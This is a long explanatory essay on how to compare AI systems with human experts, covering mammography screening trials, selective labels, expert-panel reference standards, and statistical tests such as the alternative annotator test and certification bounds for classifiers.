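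A randomised trial can measure what happens in the clinic. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported on one, the Swedish trial MASAI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The 105,934 women in the trial had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

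The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, the source of the 12% in AusDoc's headline. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with a large reduction, no change or a modest increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, since 1.18 is below 1.20, but they did not show that AI lowers the rate.

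They also report that AI raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found. The underlying counts are in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. So most of the improvement in sensitivity came from cancers that, judging by the other group, would not have surfaced within two years. Some of them would probably have grown and been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early may have helped, while others might never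 have caused harm. The trial's follow-up was too short to tell which were which.

The trial compared two ways of organising screening, and radiologists read every mammogram in both. It therefore provides evidence about radiologists working with AI, but little evidence about whether the AI alone reads mammograms better than they do. The practical case for using AI in screening depends as much on saving labour as on accuracy. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's equipment, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

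A much larger British trial will have the same limit, because a specialist will still see every scan. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to enrol nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether one specialist with AI can replace two specialists for most images.

### People whose outcomes nobody learns

When radiologists miss a breast cancer, the woman usually develops symptoms, so her outcome becomes known. In many other settings, outcomes are known only for the people whom the experts selected, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a patient has no test result if no doctor ordered the test.

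Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and send 200 for a test that reliably detects a disease. A machine reviews the same records and recommends 200 patients for the test, including 120 whom the doctors also sent.

| Who recommended the test | Patients | Tested? | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and machine | 120 | Yes | 60 |
| Doctors only | 80 | Yes | 8 |
| Machine only | 80 | No | Unknown |
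| Neither | 720 | No | Unknown |

The doctors chose 200 patients to test and found 68 cases, a yield of 34%. Nobody has tested 80 of the patients the machine chose, so its yield could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them has the disease, to 70%, if all of them do. The machine beats the doctors if more than 8 of the 80 have the disease.

A researcher who uses only the available results can overrate or underrate the machine. Among patients whom the doctors also chose to test, half of the machine's recommendations were correct, compared with 34% of all the doctors' choices. This comparison makes the machine look far better, but it leaves out the patients whom only the machine would have tested. Counting how many known cases each found favors the doctors, who found all 68 while the machine found 60. The doctors always score perfectly on this measure because the cases they missed are not counted.

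The most direct remedy is to test some of the people whom the experts passed over. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI came close to this in breast screening. An AI system examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists had cleared and rated 4,555 of them at high risk of a hidden cancer (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, which offered a random half of them an MRI scan, a more sensitive test than a mammogram.

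The researchers then counted late detections over 27 months. These were interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports rates of 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra scan and 4.8 with it. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women without the scan and 3 with it. With so few cases, the true size of the benefit is uncertain.

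The group without the scan is more informative for judging the AI. Its rate was 26.1 per 1,000, compared with just under 3 per 1,000 among the women the AI had rated as low-risk, according to Gudmundsson. The radiologists had cleared all these women, so the AI's ratings revealed a roughly ninefold difference in risk that the radiologists' verdict did not. But this isn't a direct comparison of the AI with the radiologists, because nobody asked the radiologists to rank the women they had cleared.

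Extra testing is often too expensive or unethical, as when the decision is whether to jail someone. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies how New York City judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Only released defendants can fail to return to court, so there is no outcome for those in jail. The researchers address this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.

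In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researcher knows whether each of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants returned to court. The machine picks the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail, which leaves 80 released, as many as under the strict judge. If 10 of the machine's 80 failed to return to court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80, the machine chose the ten extra people to jail better than the strict judge did.

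This method makes two assumptions. The first is that the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, since otherwise the strict judge may have had harder cases. The second is that the lenient judge is not unusually good at spotting the worst defendants. The machine starts from that judge's selection, so the comparison would credit the judge's skill to the machine. The method can test a recommendation to jail more people, but not a recommendation to release someone whom every judge would jail.

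A third remedy is to look for later events among the people nobody tested. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Many untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems soon after the visit. This shows that the doctors made a mistake only if the problem was already present at the visit and the doctors had no good unrecorded reason not to test, such as a patient too frail for treatment. As a further check, the researchers compared patients who arrived when the staff on duty tested many people with those who arrived when the staff tested few, assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike.

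### What experts may know that the data leave out

Unrecorded reasons matter beyond the problem of selective labels. An emergency doctor talks to the patient and sees how ill they look, and little of this reaches the database. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether experts use such information. A positive result means the experts know something that no algorithm could learn from the recorded data.

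Comparing accuracy can't settle whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks. Suppose the outcome is X + U + noise, where X is in the records and only the expert can see U. The algorithm uses X precisely. The expert sees both X and U, but registers only whether each is high or low, and is also inconsistent. The algorithm can then be much more accurate than the expert, even though it has no information about U and the expert has some.

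The test looks for pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical. Suppose a doctor admitted one of them to hospital and sent the other home, and only one of the two later turned out to need hospital care. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, it would be a coin toss whether the right patient was the one admitted. To turn this into a test, Alur and colleagues:

1. match patients into pairs that are as similar as possible on the recorded data;
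2. swap the two decisions within each pair with a probability of one half, and calculate the doctors' error rate after the swaps;
3. repeat this many times and count how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If they rarely do, the doctors must have been using something that isn't in the records.

The team tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded data were the nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, that make up a standard risk score called the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The outcome was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. (Selective labels were a smaller problem here than usual, because the researchers could see when discharged patients came back.)

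| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Sensitivity here is the share of patients with a bad outcome who would be admitted under the rule, and specificity is the share of the other patients who would be sent home. Each of these simple cut-offs had higher accuracy than the doctors.

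Yet the doctors passed the test for extra knowledge. The team formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data. The decision and the outcome both differed in 44 pairs, and the doctors had chosen the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance. An algorithm given only those nine facts could not have told the patients in any pair apart. A doctor might have learned by asking, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

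A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would therefore lose some of the information the doctors had, even if its overall accuracy went up. But the finding applies only to those nine facts, and an algorithm with access to the full medical record might have most of that information. The test is also hard to use when the records are detailed, because few patients have matching data. And it doesn't account for the possibility that the decision changes the outcome, as when admission to hospital prevents a death.

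The obvious next step is to combine the machine's judgements with the experts', but the extra knowledge may not improve predictions much. When Wulczyn and colleagues averaged the machine's risk groups with the pathologists' grades, the C-index rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

An objective outcome can still be a poor measure of judgement, most often because of luck. Suppose one treatment works for 70% of patients and another for 60%, and nothing shows in advance who will respond. A doctor who always chooses the first is making the best possible decision, but the treatment will still fail for about three patients in ten. If each treatment goes to just ten patients, the worse one will have more successes about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 patients each, that almost never happens. A few bad results are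 therefore weak evidence that a decision was wrong. A large sample removes the effect of luck but not of differences between patients, so a doctor who takes the sickest patients will have worse-looking results however many there are.

Choosing an outcome because it is easy to find in a database is a fault that is harder to fix. Health systems record what they spend on each patient, but spending and the use of care can mislead as measures of illness. In a 2021 presentation, Mullainathan pointed out that Black patients in the United States use less health care than white patients who are equally ill. An algorithm that predicts the use of care perfectly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. If the use of care is the standard, a doctor who judges their health correctly will score worse than the algorithm, and collecting more data will make this wrong result look more certain.

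The scoring rule can cause the same problem even when the outcome is the right one. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the emergency doctors clearly did not. About 42% of their 3,617 patients had a bad outcome. Based on the percentages in the table, the doctors wrongly sent home about 15 patients and admitted about 1,590 who could have gone home. The most accurate rule, admitting patients who score above 7, would have admitted only about 340 patients unnecessarily, but it would have sent home about 410 who needed care. It avoids roughly three unneeded admissions for each extra patient it wrongly discharges, and some of the wrongly discharged patients would die. Whether the rule is better than the doctors depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unneeded admission, and patients and hospitals should decide that before anyone calculates a performance score.

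## Build a better expert reference and score machine and experts against it alike

Many judgements never lead to a recordable outcome. For instance, after an anaesthetist injects a local anaesthetic between two muscles, no later event reliably shows how well the fluid spread, because the patient's pain also depends on many other things. When researchers have only expert opinion to go on, they can still build an answer key that is better than one expert's opinion and score both the machine and the experts against it.

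The value of a better key is easy to calculate. If a contestant is right on a share p of cases and the reference on a share q, the earlier formula for two possible answers and independent mistakes becomes:

expected agreement score = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The gap between two contestants' scores is therefore the true gap in their accuracy multiplied by 2q − 1. The table shows this for a machine that is truly 5 points more accurate than an expert.

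| Who sets the reference | Reference is right on | The 5-point lead appears as | Cases needed, relative to a perfect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, very hard task | 60% | 1.0 points | 25 times as many |
| One expert, right on 90% | 90% | 4.0 points | 1.6 times |
| Majority of three such experts | 97.2% | 4.7 points | 1.1 times |
| Majority of five such experts | 99.1% | 4.9 points | About the same |

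The last column rises steeply because halving a visible gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell it from chance. Going from one good expert to three helps far more than going from three to five. But all of this assumes that the experts make mistakes independently, and a larger panel doesn't correct mistakes they share.

### More experts, discussion and information

*Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial program for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. To build the reference, two radiologists, one with over 5 years of experience and the other with over 20, separately read the X-rays of 477 patients for seven conditions, including pneumonia, fractures and tumours. They agreed on 274 patients, then reread the X-rays of the other 203 (42.56%) together and settled on a joint answer.

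A patient presumably counted towards that share if the radiologists differed on any of the seven conditions, so they could have disagreed on as few as 6% of the 3,339 separate judgements (477 patients × 7 conditions). The disagreements still matter a great deal, because the finished reference contains only 226 positive findings, and 119 of these came from the 203 patients whom the radiologists had to discuss. If one radiologist's first reading had been the only key, many of the findings the program had to detect would have been in doubt.

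The 274 patients on whom the radiologists agreed went into the reference unchanged. This is the usual way to save experts' time, and it leaves shared errors exactly where they were. A cheap safeguard would be to send a random sample of the agreed cases to other experts as well, ideally without telling them which cases these are. (Here the radiologists' own disagreements decided which patients got a second look. Letting the machine's disagreements decide is a different procedure with problems of its own.)

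Another weakness of discussion is that the final label doesn't show why the experts agreed. A junior radiologist may give way to a senior one because the senior radiologist points out a faint line on the image, or simply out of deference to rank. Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. The votes from before the discussion are therefore worth keeping, because they show how uncertain each case was and let later researchers check whether the conclusion depends on who won the arguments.

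Giving the reference panel more information is the improvement most likely to correct errors that every expert makes, such as missing a pneumonia that shows only from the side. Schweikhard and colleagues gave their two radiologists both views and the referring doctor's notes. A panel could also see everything in the patient's file, while the machine and the experts competing with it all work from the same single image. The panel would then catch some of the mistakes that anyone looking at that image would make, and the competition would still be on equal terms.

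The program's average AUC against this reference was 0.84. With the threshold for each abnormality set to give the best balance on these same patients, it found 85% of the abnormalities and correctly ruled out about 75% of those that were absent. But no radiologist outside the reference read the same X-rays under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether a radiologist would have done better or worse.

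### When contestants help write the answer key

Adding the radiologists who made the reference as contestants would not have solved this, because they would have been scored against their own answers. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference that can make. The patients had received a nerve block, an injection between two chest muscles that numbs the area around the breastbone after heart surgery. Three anaesthetists and five general-purpose AI systems looked at 8 to 10 ultrasound frames from each patient and judged whether the anaesthetic had spread well, spread patchily or failed to reach the right layer. A senior anaesthetist then set the final reference after seeing the other three's answers.

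The main comparison covered 115 patients who had received the injection. The team used balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of successful blocks that a reader labels as the key does) and specificity (the same share for unsuccessful blocks). Random guessing scores about 50%. The three anaesthetists scored 76.9% to 91.9%, and the AI systems scored 44.6% to 66.9%.

(Balanced accuracy matters here because the reference classed three-quarters of the blocks as successful. One of the systems, Grok 4.3, called 108 of the 115 successful. It gave the same verdict as the first anaesthetist on 70.4% of patients, but its balanced score against that anaesthetist was 50.2%.)

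The senior anaesthetist's reference matched the majority vote of the three anaesthetists in all 115 cases. All three agreed on 70 patients, and one dissented on each of the other 45. The senior anaesthetist may have reached every answer independently, but we can't tell from the final labels. Either way, an anaesthetist was marked wrong only when both colleagues gave the other answer.

This rule is generous to the experts on the panel. If three experts are each right on a share p of cases and err independently, each is outvoted by the other two on p × (1 − p) of cases and so matches the panel's vote on 1 − p × (1 − p) of cases. An equally good outsider, who has no vote, matches it less often.

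| Each person is right on | Score of a panel member against the panel of three | Score of an equally accurate outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 88% |
| 70% | 79% | 61% |
| 50% (guessing) | 75% | 50% |

Three people tossing coins would each score 75% against their own majority, while a machine tossing a coin would score 50%. The advantage of helping to set the standard can reverse a ranking even when the experts are good. A machine that is right on 93% of cases would score 90.6% against the majority of three experts who are each right on 90%, just below the experts' own scores.

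Onur and colleagues recognised the problem and also compared every reader with each anaesthetist's own labels, leaving out the final reference.

| Answer key | Anaesthetists' balanced scores | AI systems' balanced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Final reference, set after seeing the three anaesthetists' answers | 76.9–91.9% | 44.6–66.9% |
| One anaesthetist's labels at a time | 57.7–72.4% | 42.3–64.9% |

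The lowest-scoring anaesthetist was 10 points above the best AI system when both were scored against the final reference. When they were scored against individual anaesthetists instead, the two groups' ranges overlapped, because both ends of the anaesthetists' range fell by about 19 points and both ends of the systems' range fell by about 2.

But overlap doesn't explain the whole 19 points. One anaesthetist's labels contain more random error than the majority vote of three, so a competent reader would score lower against them even if the reader had no vote in that majority. A system that is close to guessing would lose little from the same change. The published figures can't separate the two effects, so the team doesn't claim either that the anaesthetists were more accurate or that the AI systems were their equals.

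There are still good reasons to think that the systems were worse. Four of the five scored close to 50% against every anaesthetist. The study also included five patients who had declined the injection, so the right answer for them was on record. All four anaesthetists correctly saw no anaesthetic in any of these patients, while the AI systems wrongly reported it in 17 of their 25 answers. The test is small, and the anaesthetists may have used their experience to infer the answer from the missing needle in the pictures, but the systems were given the same pictures.

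The task was also quite different from what anaesthetists do at work. The anaesthetist who gave the injections watched the fluid spread in real time, while the readers saw still frames that a researcher had picked afterwards. The labels reflected how experts read stills, so a machine that matched or beat the experts on them would not have shown that it could judge a block in the operating theatre.

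A statistical shortcut can also create overlap. Elangovan and colleagues analysed about 201,000 mammograms from Germany's screening programme. Two doctors had read each one, and a third opinion had settled any disagreement. The researchers had no independent doctor to compare with the AI program, so they picked one of the recorded labels at random to stand in for one. On the 185,245 mammograms where the first two doctors agreed, this stand-in was 100% accurate, compared with 58% for the program.

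The stand-in was bound to get a perfect score on the agreed cases, because both labels it could draw matched the key. On the remaining mammograms it scored 67%, because the majority label had two of the three votes. A new doctor reading the same mammograms would probably have disagreed with the first two doctors sometimes, so the program's 42-point deficit on the agreed cases overstates the doctors' lead by an unknown amount.

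### Scoring each expert against the others

The cleanest design uses separate experts to set the reference and to compete against the machine, as in the *CheXpert* test images, where five radiologists set the reference and three others competed. Where experts are scarce, researchers can score one expert against a reference built from the rest, and repeat this for each expert in turn.

The machine must then be scored against the same key as the held-out expert. A key from a larger panel would have fewer errors and give the machine an undeserved advantage. If experts are each right on 90% of cases, one of them scored against a single colleague gets 82%, while a machine of the same accuracy scored against the majority of three experts gets 88%.

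Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this design into a formal test. They wanted to know when researchers may use a language model's labels in place of people's. Their procedure needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 cases. For each expert in turn, the researcher:

1. sets that expert aside and calculates, for every case, what share of the remaining experts gave the machine's answer and what share gave the held-out expert's answer;
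2. calculates ρ(machine), the share of cases on which the machine's figure is at least as high as the expert's, and ρ(expert), the share on which the expert's figure is at least as high as the machine's, so that ties count for both;
3. tests whether the data show, beyond chance, that

ρ(machine) > ρ(expert) − ε

The term ε allows for machines being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers. If the condition holds, the machine "wins" against that expert. The winning rate is the share of experts it wins against, after a statistical correction for running several tests at once. A machine passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5.

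Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases and three experts, A, B and C. Expert A is the one held out.

| What happened | Cases | Counts towards ρ(machine) | Counts towards ρ(expert A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and A gave the same answer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| They differed, and B and C both sided with A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| They differed, and B and C both sided with the machine | 3 | 3 | 0 |
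| They differed, and B and C split | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 91 (ρ = 0.91) | 97 (ρ = 0.97) |

Expert A did better than the machine on nine cases and worse on three. The machine still wins the comparison with A, because 0.91 exceeds 0.97 − 0.2 = 0.77 by more than chance would explain. If the figures for B and C are the same, the machine has a winning rate of 1 and passes the test, even though it did worse than every expert.

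This is reasonable in a test of replacement, since a hospital or research team may reasonably accept slightly worse labels if they cost almost nothing. But passing the test supports only the claim that the model is an acceptable substitute, and a claim of superiority needs other evidence. The allowance is also largest when the experts are most skilled, which is a little awkward.

The choice of ε can determine the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four language models on ten datasets. With ε above 0.3, all four passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, they failed on nearly every one.

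### Why setting the allowance to zero is not enough

Setting ε to 0, so that the machine has to do better than the experts outright, does not solve the problem. In the example of 100 X-rays from the first section, the machine wins nine cases against either expert and loses one. If we relax the rule about three experts, that is enough to pass even with no allowance. But the same answers fitted two opposite interpretations, and under one of them the machine was less accurate than either expert.

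A proof by Calderon and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the machine that does best on their test always gives the experts' majority answer. If the held-out expert is in the majority, the machine has given the same answer and ties. If the expert is in the minority, removing that expert takes one vote from the minority answer and none from the majority, so the machine scores higher. The machine therefore never scores lower than an expert on any case, and ρ(machine) is 1.

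As with plain agreement scores, a machine scores higher by repeating the profession's mistakes than by correcting them. In the worked example, A, B and C all disagree with the machine on nine cases. Each case counts against the machine three times, once for every expert held out. These may be the machine's worst errors or the only cases where it is right and the experts are wrong, and the test scores them the same either way.

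To test for superiority, Calderon and colleagues use correct answers in place of the remaining experts and set ε to 0. The winning rate then shows what a comparison of averages can hide. In their example, a model scores 70 in an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

When there are no correct answers to score against, the best substitute is a better-informed panel that includes none of the contestants. If a machine scores higher than individual experts against such a panel, with no allowance, it is better than they are at reaching the panel's conclusions. This is evidence of better judgement wherever the panel is more likely to be right than a single expert, but we can't use it to judge the mistakes that the panel and the experts share.

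### Ratios of agreement

*Discrepancy Ratio*, a 2020 conference paper by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, takes a related approach. It uses a single number to compare a model's predictions with those of human experts, allowing for how much the experts differ among themselves. The paper reports that on two medical imaging tasks, its models did far better than the average expert and better than the best one.

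The simplest ratio of this kind would be:

agreement ratio = average agreement between machine and experts ÷ average agreement between pairs of experts

In the worked example, the machine agrees with each expert on 80 cases. If each pair of experts agrees on 86, the ratio is 80 ÷ 86 = 0.93, so the machine agrees with the experts slightly less than they agree with one another. For the 100 X-rays, the ratio is 90 ÷ 82 = 1.10, whichever of the two readings is true. A ratio above 1 means that the machine agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another, but it doesn't show that the machine is better than the best of them at finding disease.

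*Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a more elaborate version that it credits to Lovchinsky's team. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and passes each kappa through the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kappa)) before averaging. This function compresses the scale, which can make a machine look better than it is. If the experts agree with one another perfectly and a machine agrees with them only at chance level, the ratio is still 0.50 ÷ 0.73, or 0.68.

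### What happened when researchers checked the test against known answers

Calderon's test requires the same people to label all or most of the cases, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their method draws three people's labels for each case and then swaps one of them, at random, for the machine's. It calculates the agreement within the all-human panel (Rₕ) and within the mixed panel (Rₘ), using a measure that corrects for chance, and repeats this on many random resamples of the cases. The machine passes if, in about 95% of the resamples,

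(Rₘ − Rₕ) + 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ) > 0

The second term is again an allowance. If people's agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall to just above 0.56.

One of their 20 datasets allowed a check against correct answers. It consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with both the original labels and many people's later answers. The average person was right on 94% of the photographs. The team ran 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

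So agreement can be a good guide to accuracy. It probably works here because people who mislabel a blurry photograph mostly do so at random, so the majority is nearly always right. In one of the same paper's simulations, this condition failed because the labellers split into a larger and a smaller camp, each with its own idea of the correct answers. A model that followed the larger camp usually passed, and one that followed the smaller camp rarely did when the larger camp dominated. If the smaller camp is the one that understands the problem, the test will reject the better model. Omar and colleagues also warn that their method can't detect errors that a model shares with the people it replaces.

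Recent models pass about half the time. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 95 of 201 pairings passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. When every model was prompted to reason step by step, only 71 pairings passed. In 49 of these 71, replacing a person's label with the model's made the panel agree more.

Omar and colleagues suggest that the model is then "a better alternative to recruiting another annotator from the same pool." That is fair if the goal is consistent labels, but a model that tends to vote with the majority will raise agreement whether the majority is right or wrong. Many of these tasks, such as judging whether a remark is ironic, may have no correct answer beyond what most people think.

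A system can pass the test without skill in two ways. One is to give the most common answer every time. In a set of ratings of machine-written summaries, the majority gave 89% of them the top mark for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top mark would pass. They propose giving more weight to the rarer answers, much as balanced accuracy does. The other way is to be compared with people who barely agree among themselves. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even random answers begin to pass once human agreement drops below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

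### How uncertain cases make experts and beginners look alike

Low agreement also makes ordinary accuracy scores hard to interpret, since nobody knows what a good score would be. Elangovan and colleagues offer a simple formula for what to expect of an expert. Let p_d be the share of experts who give the majority answer to a question. If another expert from the same profession answers independently, the chance of matching the majority is also p_d, so

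expected accuracy = p_d

If experts agree more on some cases than on others, the expected accuracy is the average of p_d over all cases. Suppose a panel of five is unanimous on 50% of cases, splits four to one on 30% and splits three to two on 20%. A new expert should then score 0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 86%. A machine that scores 86% has done about as well as an expert would, even though that score may look mediocre.

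The formula fits the *CheXpert* radiologists fairly well. When the panel of five split three to two, the formula predicts 60% accuracy, and the three other radiologists averaged 63%. When the five were unanimous, it predicts 100%, but the others averaged 95%, so a unanimous vote evidently makes a case look more certain than it is.

On the most uncertain cases, an expert scores 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With ten such cases, a guesser has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, and the expert has a 17% chance. With 100 cases, even the expert has almost no chance of reaching 80%. A test made up largely of such cases will rank experts, beginners and machines more or less by luck. This is why Elangovan and colleagues consider their breakdown by level of agreement critical when the overall score falls below about 80%.

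Their results for enlarged hearts show both the value and the drawback of this. Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 and the three radiologists averaged 0.68. On the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. But only six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart. The published rates imply that the model found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. Its accuracy on the same X-rays was 91%, compared with 98% for the radiologists. The model seems to have been worse, but its F1 fell by almost half because of a handful of images.

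F1 is especially sensitive to this because it depends on how common the condition is. If m is the share of cases that the majority calls positive, the formula becomes

expected F1 = (2 × m × p_d) ÷ (2 × m × p_d + 1 − p_d)

An expert who matches the majority on 90% of cases can expect an F1 of 0.90 if 50% of the cases are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. Researchers who plan to report results by level of agreement therefore need enough positive cases at each level, and should publish how many there were.

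Expected accuracy is the score we would expect from a typical expert, and a machine can exceed it. A machine that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, however closely the experts were split. Consider a large number of cases that split three to two, where a typical expert would score 60%. If a machine scores 75% on them, it has learned to predict the majority's answer better than a typical expert can. But two in five experts gave the other answer on those cases, and they may well have been right.

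## Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the true answers

When a panel splits three to two, the votes show that the case is uncertain but not which side is right. Some statistical methods nevertheless estimate, from the recorded answers alone, how often each person or machine is right. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, designed one for claims that a machine outperforms people. They calculate the highest accuracy the average expert could have and the lowest accuracy the machine could have. If the machine's minimum is above the average expert's maximum, they certify the machine as better than the average expert.

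### A ceiling for the experts and a floor for the machine

The ceiling starts from the fact that two experts who are both right must agree. They can also agree by making the same mistake, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues then assume that when one expert is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is reasonable if some cases are easy for everyone. It follows that

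agreement between two experts ≥ chance that both are right ≥ first expert's accuracy × second expert's accuracy

Averaging this over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the experts' average accuracy, so

average expert accuracy ≤ U = √(mean pairwise agreement)

The mean includes each expert paired with themselves, which always counts as 100% agreement. For example, three experts who are each right on 90% of cases, with independent errors, agree with one another 82% of the time. Of the nine pairs, three are self-pairs at 100% and six are at 82%, so the mean is 88% and U is 93.8%. Their true accuracy is 90%, so U is a correct but loose ceiling. With ten such experts, U drops to 91.5%.

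Leaving out the self-pairs gives √0.82, or 90.6%, for any number of these experts. Xu and colleagues call this the approximate bound and use it for their confidence scores. It is usually closer to the true accuracy, but it can be too low when experts differ in skill. If one expert is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on half the cases. The approximate bound is then 71%, below their average accuracy of 75%.

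The strict upper bound, which includes the self-pairs, doesn't need the assumption about experts, because it holds however their mistakes overlap. Suppose a share s of the panel is right on some case. If we draw two experts at random, allowing the same one twice, the chance that both are right is s². The average of s over all cases is the experts' average accuracy, and the average of s² can't be smaller than the square of that accuracy.

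The floor for the machine is less secure. The researcher combines the experts' answers into one label, usually by majority vote, and counts how often the machine gives the same answer. This agreement score, L, is what most benchmarks report as accuracy. To see how it relates to true accuracy, let e be the share of cases on which the combined label is wrong. Among those cases, let r be the share on which the machine is right and w the share on which it repeats the panel's wrong answer. Then

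machine's true accuracy = L + e × (r − w)

because L gives the machine credit for the mistakes it repeats and no credit for the ones it corrects. If r is at least as large as w, the machine's true accuracy is at least L. So the method assumes that when the panel is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues call this assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it. With two possible answers, a guesser would correct half the panel's mistakes. But a machine can do worse than guessing on these cases if it has learned to make the same mistakes. In reading 2 of the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the machine was wrong on every case that expert A got wrong, so the assumption rules out that reading before anyone looks at the data.

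### The confidence score

Both L and U come from a limited number of cases, N, so a small gap between them could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If each of N independent measurements lies between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true value by at least t in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nt²). They divide the gap into an allowance t_u for error in the ceiling and an allowance t_l for error in the floor, chosen so that the two bounds just meet:

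L − t_l = √(U² + t_u)

The confidence that the machine is better is then at least

S = 1 − exp(−2N × t_u²) − exp(−2N × t_l²)

A simple rule sets t_u to half of L − U, but a computer search can find a division that gives a higher score. The score S accounts only for the uncertainty from having too few cases. It leaves out the chance that the assumption behind the floor is false, so a score of 0.99 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the machine is better.

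### Coloured shapes and pairs of sentences

Xu and colleagues first tried the method where they knew the true answers. A program drew 100 pictures of 20 to 40 coloured objects, and ten online workers said which of three colours was the most common. On another 100 pictures, they chose the most common of five shapes. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the colour pictures and 54.2% of the shape pictures.

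The team compared the workers with image-recognition models that located the objects so that a program could count them. The estimated lower bound on a model's accuracy never exceeded its true accuracy, and the estimated upper bound on the workers' accuracy never fell below theirs. The method certified the better-trained model as more accurate than the workers once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. It did not clearly certify a weaker model that was only slightly better than the workers at colours.

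The assumption behind the floor also held. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages match 17 and 11 pictures out of 19, so there is little evidence for the weaker model. More importantly, the models had learned to find objects in computer-generated pictures, without using the workers' answers, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. Learning such mistakes is the main danger when a machine trains on experts' labels.

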